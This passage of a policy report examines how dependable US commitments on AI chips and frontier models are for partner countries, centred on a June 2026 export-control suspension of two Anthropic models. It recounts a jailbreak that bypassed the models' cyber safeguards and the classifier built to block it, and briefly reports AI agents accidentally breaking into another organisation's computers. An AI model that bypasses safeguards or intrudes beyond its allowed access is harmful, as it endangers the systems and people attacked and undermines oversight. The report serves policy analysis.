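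The United States has gone furthest on chips in its deals with the Gulf states. In May 2025 Trump and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large. Washington signed an AI partnership with Saudi Arabia that November. The Commerce Department then authorised the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, with security and reporting conditions. Unlike the partnerships, which are political, these authorisations are legal permissions to ship chips. No other partner received such permission as part of a declaration. The deals also bring investment to American data centres, which gives Washington a reason to keep its word for as long as the investment continues.

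Britain, Japan and South Korea signed "technology prosperity deals" with the United States in September and October 2025. The deals cover joint research, standards and AI adoption, but include no chip quota or guarantee of access to models. Britain's memorandum takes effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal. In December 2025, within three months of the signing, Washington suspended work on it, partly over Britain's digital services tax and food rules. The continuity test is meant to detect this kind of linkage. The damage was limited because the suspension stopped only official cooperation, and British firms could still buy American chips and models.

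### Pax Silica and the declarations that followed

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025 with a short declaration. Its seven signatories were Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). By the second summit in June 2026, the coalition had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Canada and Mexico had still not joined.

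The *Pax Silica Declaration* deals with access in one sentence, in which the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Elsewhere they list frontier models as part of that stack. This commits them only to try. The text doesn't define a trusted partner or name anyone to decide who is one, so a country can sign and still not qualify. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the promise a complete reversal of earlier American policy, which had rationed chips by country, and adds that no licensing requirements are attached to it yet.

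The signatories also undertake to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from undue access, but the declaration does not specify which aim takes priority when they conflict. When The National (2026) asked about the restrictions during the June 2026 suspension, a State Department representative said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was built on that understanding. If so, Washington could cut members off from a model without breaking its promises to them.

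The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed the declaration is not legally binding. The article appeared in China's state-run Global Times, which has a strong incentive to belittle the coalition, but the verbs in the declaration also suggest that it is not binding. Tao cites a report that France, among the most vocal sceptics, sees the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

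The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes one practical benefit of membership, a concierge service that helps members buy American AI. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results, and argues that concrete projects or a line in a congressional budget would make it more credible.

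At the June summit, 35 countries and regions signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The signatories "intend to work together" to help industry build data centres, expand access to AI compute and advance innovation in trusted models, both open and closed. The statement names no supplier, quantity or date. In much of the rest, the signatories promise to support light regulation, so a partner that signed made a political commitment about its own AI laws. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 was still in force on the day they signed.

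Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, discussed a firmer promise on models that month. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that their summit in Evian, France, included talks on a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other nations access to advanced American models. A published list of members and models would give partners more to rely on than any of the declarations does.

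Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The State Department's release, partly reproduced by Targeted News Service, gives the signatories as "the United States and nine Pax Silica participants". The nine partners, also listed by Combs (2026) in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Some press reports give the number of partners as eight, probably because of headlines such as the Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), which names India and the United States before counting the others. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), the Financial Times expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within days, although some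 EU members feared that Washington's rules were too broad.

This declaration is mostly about protection. The signatories broadly defined sensitive technology to include software, materials and know-how, and critical infrastructure to include ports, energy systems and digital platforms. They also planned five working groups, one on AI adoption. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text creates no new trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and Ifeng points out that there is no common list of controlled technologies. The signatories promise to work together against economic coercion but do not name China. A partner could in principle cite that promise to Washington during a tariff dispute, but there is no body to which it could take a complaint.

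### How Washington can withdraw access

The main power comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 with no expiry date. It authorises the president to control exports of goods, software and technology, and their later movement between or within foreign countries. American chips therefore remain under American jurisdiction after delivery. A Malaysian data centre, for example, may need a licence from Washington to resell its Nvidia processors to a company in another country.

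The Act allows controls for national security and for foreign policy. Foreign policy is broad enough that a president could fit many disputes with a partner into it. Congress added some restraint by telling the executive to consider the effect on the American economy and declaring that controls work best when other countries join them. But these are statements of policy, and a foreign customer cannot enforce them in court.

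The Commerce Department applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product's category, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most ordinary commercial products can go to most countries without a licence, but advanced AI chips cannot. Washington required licences to send them to China from October 2022, and a year later extended the requirement to other countries, including the Gulf states. The departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review applications, normally within 90 days. The regulations allow the bureau to revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice, and the same applies to the Gulf companies' authorisations.

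Officials can also require a licence without writing a new rule. The regulations let the bureau inform a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or country because of the risk of a military or other dangerous use. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The bureau can give the notice by telephone if a written version follows within two working days. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and nobody has to publish the letter.

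These letters go to the exporter, so the foreign customer hears about the change second-hand. In August 2023, for example, Nvidia disclosed in a filing that the US government now required licences for sales of its best chips to some customers in the Middle East. The government issued its public rule for the region two months later. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, expects the bureau to keep using such letters for new AI models and warns that requirements imposed this way are more likely to change or be reversed suddenly.

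European law gives national authorities a similar power. Under the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, they can inform an exporter that an unlisted product needs a licence. A partner that replaced American suppliers with European ones would still be exposed to sudden controls. The American power matters more because so much of the world's AI supply falls under it.

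The last of these powers, the deemed-export rule, applies inside the United States. It treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Green-card holders and refugees are exempt. If exporting a technology to India requires a licence, so does showing it to an Indian engineer on a work visa in California or a visiting researcher from New Delhi. A control aimed at foreign countries can therefore also remove foreign staff from the American teams that build or use a model.

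It is less clear how far the export regulations cover hosted access. They developed around machines, blueprints and files, which a foreigner can receive, whereas someone who queries a hosted model receives only answers. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing capacity over the internet was a service and not in itself an export. One view is that the same reasoning covers a chatbot. The government can reply that explaining how to break into a power grid's control system is a transfer of technology, whatever form the answer takes. In June 2026 it took the broader view and imposed export controls on two hosted Anthropic models. HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

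Other laws could produce the same result. For example, the emergency law that Trump used for his 2025 tariffs still allows a president to block transactions with foreigners. A ruling that the export regulations do not cover chatbots would therefore help a partner less than its lawyers might hope.

### Who can appeal

Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by one of the bureau's administrative decisions has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary of commerce who heads the bureau. The under secretary has no fixed deadline but must decide within a reasonable time. The bureau's decision stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it. This procedure cannot be used to challenge a regulation. An American exporter that has lost a licence can easily appeal because it has the paperwork and knows the reasons for the decision.

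A foreign customer is in a weaker position. If the Norwegian hospital from the first section lost its model because of a letter to an American developer, it might count as an affected person, but it would have to contest a letter it had probably never seen. A foreign company on Washington's Entity List, a register of buyers subject to special licence requirements, has a separate route. It can petition a committee of officials from several departments, which can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

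American courts offer little help, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies. In 2020 the Commerce Department listed Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, over alleged forced labour. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing while the case continued, holding that the company could not use ordinary review and would have to show that the department had plainly exceeded its legal powers. Companies can also still bring constitutional claims. Legion, a legal technology company with offices and staff in Canada, sued over the June 2026 suspension, and the law firm HSF Kramer expects more such cases. But the firm notes that Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and suggests that other companies may get faster results that way.

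Partner governments have no formal appeal. They can complain at the World Trade Organization, but its rules contain a national security exception, and the United States has long maintained that each country judges for itself when the exception applies. The organisation's appeals body has also lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, because US administrations of both parties blocked new appointments. A partner's only practical recourse is to call someone senior in Washington, which may work well for Japan but badly for Kenya.

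### How quickly a partner's status can change

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted the world into three tiers for buying advanced chips:

| Tier | Who was in it | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No national cap |
| 2 | Roughly 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the UAE | About 50,000 H100-class chips per country from 2025 to 2027, with ways to obtain more |
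| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | In effect barred |

The cap limited total processing power to the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company each year did not count towards it. A country could roughly double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, and trusted data centre operators could apply for larger allowances. The rule also restricted transfers of the parameters of the most powerful closed models, but not of open-weight models.

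Many governments resented their place in the second tier. Poland, a NATO member that spends heavily on defence, was in the same tier as countries that had no alliance with the United States. The Atlantic Council reports that India, Singapore and the UAE objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by marking them as second-class.

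Poland had therefore spent four months in the second tier, though the caps never took effect, and then became an unrestricted buyer of chips again. The UAE's position changed more. It had needed licences since 2023, got a capped quota on paper in January 2025 and announced one of the world's largest AI campuses with Trump in May. By November 2026, India, Singapore and the UAE had all signed the San Francisco Declaration. An American election caused these changes, since none of these governments had changed its own conduct enough to explain them.

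The reversal of the Diffusion Rule benefited most partners, but it also shows that a new administration can withdraw its predecessor's concessions as freely as its restrictions. The rule was rigid, but it specified each country's category, its limit and how to raise that limit, and it gave companies four months to prepare. The new administration replaced it with negotiation, which got the UAE far more chips than its quota but left other countries without a published standard to point to. The Diffusion Rule therefore provided better notice and recourse than what followed, though it gave most of the second tier worse access.

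Both administrations also used the same legal tools. The Biden administration sent Nvidia letters restricting its China sales in 2022 and its Middle East sales in 2023, and the Trump administration sent one restricting sales of the H20 chip in 2025. The risk to partners is therefore unlikely to disappear when Trump leaves office. The two presidents differed in how they ranked partners and how openly they bargained, but each could change the ranking alone.

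### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new frontier models before releasing them to the public. Officials may take up to 30 days to examine a model, mainly for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and for other threats to national security. The order also called for benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models", those powerful enough to warrant the review. It expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

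The detailed framework was reportedly finished in early August, but the administration has not published it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still do not know which models it covers or who has seen the text. It is also unclear whether a company in the programme may share its models with other governments. This matters to a partner with its own testing body, because an unpublished clause could deny it access to the models it most needs to examine.

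Critics call the arrangement licensing in disguise. Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The administration signed an order that promised no licensing, then imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared the list of participants with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner thinks any developer watching this would conclude that it needs permission.

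The administration maintains that the programme is voluntary and that it balances American leadership in AI against real dangers to critical infrastructure. That position has some merit. A developer that skips the review breaks no law, whereas one that operates without a required licence normally does, and OpenAI waited less than two weeks. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to secret standards controlled by a president with a record of punishing opponents, and he wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. He regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. HSF Kramer, which has no party position to defend, reaches a similar practical conclusion, that the threat of last-minute export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay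 out.

The critics' description is close to literal for foreign users. The government has no obvious general power to stop an American company from releasing a model to Americans, so it has to rely on persuasion and fear at home. For releases abroad, it can impose a licence requirement by letter. A developer that refuses the review therefore risks losing its foreign customers first, and those customers have no say in whether it cooperates. Partners might still gain from the arrangement, because a month of testing could keep a dangerous model away from criminals who would attack Polish and Brazilian networks along with American ones. But partners cannot judge whether it works that way, because they are not allowed to read the document.

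### Promises against powers

The scores below rate what each commitment obliges Washington to do, regardless of how it has behaved. "Weak" means a partner can cite something in the text or the surrounding incentives, and "partial" means a legal instrument gives someone a limited claim.

| Commitment | What it offers | What can override it | Continuity | Notice | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
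| AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320, July 2025 | Packages of American AI, with financing | A new order, or refusal of a licence | Weak | None | None |
| Gulf chip deals, 2025 | Licensed chip sales | Revocation of the licence | Partial | None | Partial, mainly for the exporter |
| Technology prosperity deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, 2025 | Joint research and standards | Suspension by Washington | Weak | None | None |
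| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | An effort to give "trusted partners" access | A new rule, or a letter to one company | Weak | None | None |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | An intention to expand access to compute | A new rule, or a letter to one company | Weak | None | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Mostly joint protection of technology | A new rule, or a letter to one company | None | Weak, if the working groups pass on warnings | None |
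| No-licensing clause of Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Release of models without a permit | A letter to the developer, for foreign users | Weak | None | None |

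## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to frontier models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within five hours nobody, including Americans, could use them, and the order stayed in force for 18 days. The suspension is the most direct test of American reliability in frontier AI, but officials, the company and foreign governments give different accounts of what it was about.

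### How partners gained access and lost it

Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to sell to the public and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. The 12 launch partners were all American technology or financial firms, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune account based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Membership soon grew to about 50.

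On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The countries include Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times list cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the Canadian government also got access that month. Anthropic offered the model to the EU after weeks of negotiation.

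The US government had a say in this expansion. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. US officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Press reports identified it as SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for the suspicion. Anthropic withdrew the company's access. The White House says it first threatened export controls at this point, but a source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic acted without any such threat.

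Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that detect requests for help with hacking and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing members. In the weeks before the launch, the US government and UK AISI helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company says officials knew the release date and did not object.

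That week researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models, found a jailbreak that bypassed some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. The next morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before Anthropic made either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and threatened civil and criminal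 penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, since an account doesn't show whether the person using it is foreign. The deemed-export rule also covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, so the company would have had to bar some of the people who worked on the models from accessing them.

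Lutnick seems to have expected a complete shutdown. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned him that night to say the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If the official is right, Washington wanted the models offline, and foreign users were the legal means of reaching an American company rather than the target.

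### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington within two days, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. The next day Trump and Amodei attended the same lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, and Trump later said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat. Meanwhile CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, were examining Anthropic's changes to the safeguards. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, they rejected the early versions as inadequate.

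On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), all of them American (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

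The repair was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it blocks the technique that Amazon reported in over 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also announced four commitments to the US government:

- early access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release;
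- prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and compute for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear how far the four commitments were required for reinstatement, because neither side published the settlement terms and Anthropic describes some of the commitments as a continuation of earlier work. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. None of the commitments gives another government a right to warnings or test results, although Anthropic hopes the arrangement will become a template for global coordination.

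Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer than the 18 days for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington on when international partners could have it. On 1 July, a European Commission spokesperson told Axios that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions about access and had OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

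On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced a limited release of GPT-5.6 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the government approved the partners who could use this preview. The company held daily technical talks with officials, who then allowed a broad launch in July.

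Washington did not need an export order in this case. OpenAI had not yet released the model, so nobody lost access, and Americans outside the chosen group also had to wait. Still, the delay suggests that the June order was part of a wider policy. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that rival models posed no comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos, and that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government.

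By September the administration was running a "trusted partner" programme that gives selected companies the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, although outsiders do not understand how the programme works. Foreign companies that do not know the criteria cannot work towards meeting them. If a partner country's banks and power companies are left off the list, American competitors and infrastructure operators get a head start in finding and repairing flaws.

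The list is a milder restriction than the June order because it delays access without removing it. It is hard to say how many other restrictions followed it in the autumn, because the Commerce Department's letters to companies can stay private. The department could not have hidden another worldwide shutdown of a popular model, but it could have barred one foreign customer from one model by December without anyone else knowing.

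### Three explanations of the order

The administration justified the suspension on national security grounds. Officials believed that the jailbreak gave users dangerous hacking abilities, and one of them says the government ran its own tests once it understood the problem. Several facts support this account. The warning came from a company that stood to lose billions of dollars if Anthropic suffered. The NSA had been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 launched, partly because of the dispute over the Korean company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, by the former Pentagon official Matthew Ferren, says the White House was also reacting to reports that unauthorised people had got into restricted models. But the government has not published its tests, and Lutnick's letter contained no details of the threat.

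Anthropic replied that Amazon's finding was narrow. Its own testing showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If this is right, attackers could still get the same capabilities from other models after Canadians were barred from Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Other cybersecurity experts made the same point as Anthropic about rival models in an open letter.

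Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers extracted. Officials could reasonably have worried about what more skilled people might produce with the same technique. Anthropic's 2 June announcement also supports their concern. It said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos. The company launched Fable 5 a week later. It says that it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

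Some critics suspect that the order was politically motivated, meant to punish Anthropic or make it more compliant. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American business. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. After the June order, one administration official said of the company, "They screwed us." A source close to the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy" might resolve the dispute. The Decoder reads Axios's reporting as a sign that the White House wanted to send a message. A White House official denies any link with the Pentagon dispute. The restriction on GPT-5.6 is also evidence against a simple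 grudge, because OpenAI was on much better terms with Trump, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order with penalties like Anthropic's.

These explanations are compatible. Most plausibly, officials had a genuine worry and handled it more abruptly because they distrusted the company. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip controls in the Biden administration, came close to this view four days after the order. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), he called the security problem real and the policy chaotic, and wondered whether personal animosity meant that the same thing would never happen to OpenAI or Google.

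There is much less evidence that Washington used the suspension as leverage over allied governments. Reports of its talks with London and Brussels mention no American demand in return for access. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from the conservative outlet Human Events, relays the administration's justification for refusing allies, that America was "making sure the technology is protected". In July the Commission said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" in a planned technology dialogue with the United States, which suggests Brussels expected such a demand later.

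### What partners said and what they changed

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, was the first G7 leader to comment, on 14 June during a visit to Ireland. He said that the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American suppliers, but that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" (Gillies and Ma 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The mistake, he said, would be to accept the situation and fail to diversify. His target of doubling Canada's non-American exports in a decade was already in place and mostly concerns goods unrelated to AI. Three days later Canada supported a proposal for a US-led coalition on AI rules, which Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis made at a G7 lunch (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The lunch ended without a binding agreement.

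The European Commission objected on the same day as Carney. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The Commission then opened talks with the White House, because Anthropic could no longer grant access on its own.

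France reacted most sharply. President Macron welcomed American officials' recognition of the dangers of frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist". He led G7 talks on gaining access to the models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, though the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) gives no amount. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, treated the suspension as a significant step towards making such cutoffs normal. Bruno Retailleau and Gabriel Attal, two candidates in the 2027 presidential election, also took up the issue. Attal said that "the AI war has already begun", according to European Business Magazine's *‘The AI War Has Already Begun’*.

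Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, took the ban as evidence of how Washington sees Europe. Sergey Lagodinsky, another German member, suggested that the EU pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. In the UAE, which had negotiated its own chip supply with Washington, the assistant foreign minister Omran Sharaf asked for trusted partners to be "included in the process", so that everyone would apply similar standards without having them imposed. Downing Street asked the White House to exempt Britain and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

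Actual changes in spending or policy were much smaller. The largest European plan, the technological sovereignty package that the Commission published on 3 June, came before the order (Nolan, 2026). It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and attract €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The July invitation to build large AI data centres also continued a plan that the Commission had announced in 2025. Euronews (2026) found that European governments were far from agreeing on how much they would pay to reduce their dependence.

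The clearest new step brought Europe closer to the United States. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration while the order was still in force and sent a delegation to Washington to prepare the technology dialogue. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that benefits when governments want alternatives, says governments plan to work with the American system where they can and build around it where they cannot. Governments rarely change their budgets within a few weeks, so it is too early to conclude that the outrage will have no effect. But the June statements alone are weak evidence that partners will reduce their reliance on the United States.

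### Continuity, notice and recourse

The scores differ by model:

| Model | Continuity | Notice | Recourse for partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Mixed: foreigners and Americans lost and regained it together | Failed | Failed |
| Mythos 5 | Failed: American organisations got it back first | Failed | Failed |
| GPT-5.6 | Mostly untested: a delay, with no service withdrawn | Partial: OpenAI announced the limits and expected a wider release within weeks | No sign of any |

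The best defence of the United States on continuity is that it treated its own citizens no better for the first two weeks. The order singled out no ally, came with no demands from Washington, and was fully reversed for Fable 5.

The defence is much weaker for Mythos 5. When officials decided that some users could safely have it, they chose only Americans. They cannot easily plead that they lacked time to vet allied defenders, because they had recently approved a list that included many foreign organisations. A European hospital network or a Japanese power company faced the same attackers as its American counterparts but had to wait longer for the tool. Washington also refused access to Britain, whose testers had helped to examine Fable's safeguards. These decisions are the strongest evidence from June that American officials put partners' security well below their own.

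Even Anthropic had only a few hours' notice, and foreign customers found out when the models stopped working. The French council's note emphasises the lack of warning. Haste is defensible if officials believed that attackers were about to use the jailbreak, and describing a security hole to dozens of governments risks spreading it. But officials could have told close allies the same day that a cutoff was coming, and roughly why, without describing the technique. The White House also says it had been considering export controls on Anthropic for about two weeks, which was enough time to decide who would notify the British, Canadian and Japanese governments.

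Anthropic had some recourse. Its engineers could present their evidence to government specialists and change the safeguards until the specialists were satisfied. Nobody published the standard they had to meet, and Anthropic says the government first presented its own evidence only verbally, but the process led to a reversal. Macron could plead with Trump over lunch, Britain could request an exemption, and the EU could send negotiators, but no partner government could make a technical case to the people who decided. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration how companies can appeal and how it will avoid disrupting allied users.

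Critics also argue that the order damaged American security. Ferren argues that the United States had a brief opportunity to repair its software before China developed a model like Mythos, and that the suspension took up part of that time. Allies also lost time to repair their networks. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the administration could not sustain the control while similar abilities were available elsewhere. The senators note that the share price of a Chinese AI company on the US Entity List roughly doubled after the order. This suggests that investors expected it to gain customers, although share prices can jump for many reasons.

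### How much one case can establish

The June order showed that Washington can end foreign access to a hosted frontier model in an afternoon and is willing to do so to its closest allies. It also showed that a company worth nearly $1 trillion will comply the same evening, even when it thinks the decision is mistaken. Before June, officials had warned of an American "kill switch" only as a possibility. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence but had "never really felt" it.

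A single case cannot show how often this will happen. Mythos was the first model to alarm US officials so much, and they were improvising. Governments sometimes handle a second emergency better because they built a procedure after the first. McGuire, who is critical of the administration's methods, also says that rules for frontier models are difficult to design, and that the Biden administration spent a year discussing its chip rule alone. However, the government's September list shows that officials turned part of the improvised arrangement into a programme without explaining their criteria.

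The case is also weak evidence of how much a longer cutoff would hurt. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few hospitals or tax offices could have built anything important on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. A partner should therefore not use the modest damage in June to estimate the harm from losing a model its staff have used for two years.

The June suspension does not show what Washington would do if it wanted something from a partner. The order had a safety reason, whether or not it was a sufficient one, and officials lifted it after technical changes, whereas the pause in aid to Ukraine ended with a concession from Kyiv. Both happened quickly, however, and a president who wanted to bargain with access to AI now has a tested way to withdraw it.

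It is also unclear how much the suspension reflects this administration in particular rather than the American state in general. The Biden administration also restricted exports of advanced models, but McGuire recalls that it generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American business. A similar exemption in June would have let foreign engineers in the United States keep working with the models, but it would not have helped users in Ottawa or Paris.

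## Whether safety tests and warnings reach partner governments

A country that uses no American models still needs to know what they can do, because attackers can use them against anyone. Also, if a model tends to make the same security mistake when it writes code, that mistake ends up in software installed all over the world. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, have also begun to break into other organisations' computers by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models did this to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers in many countries. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which was covering an open letter whose signatories expected AI to be behind a growing number of complex cyberattacks in the coming months.

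Warnings lose their value quickly. A power grid operator has to learn which flaw to repair before an attacker finds it, and a vague alert a month later is nearly useless. Few governments can find such flaws themselves, because this requires early access to the AI model and specialists who know how to break software. Most partners therefore depend on what American companies and agencies, and one British institute, choose to tell them.

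### How the British institute tests a model

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

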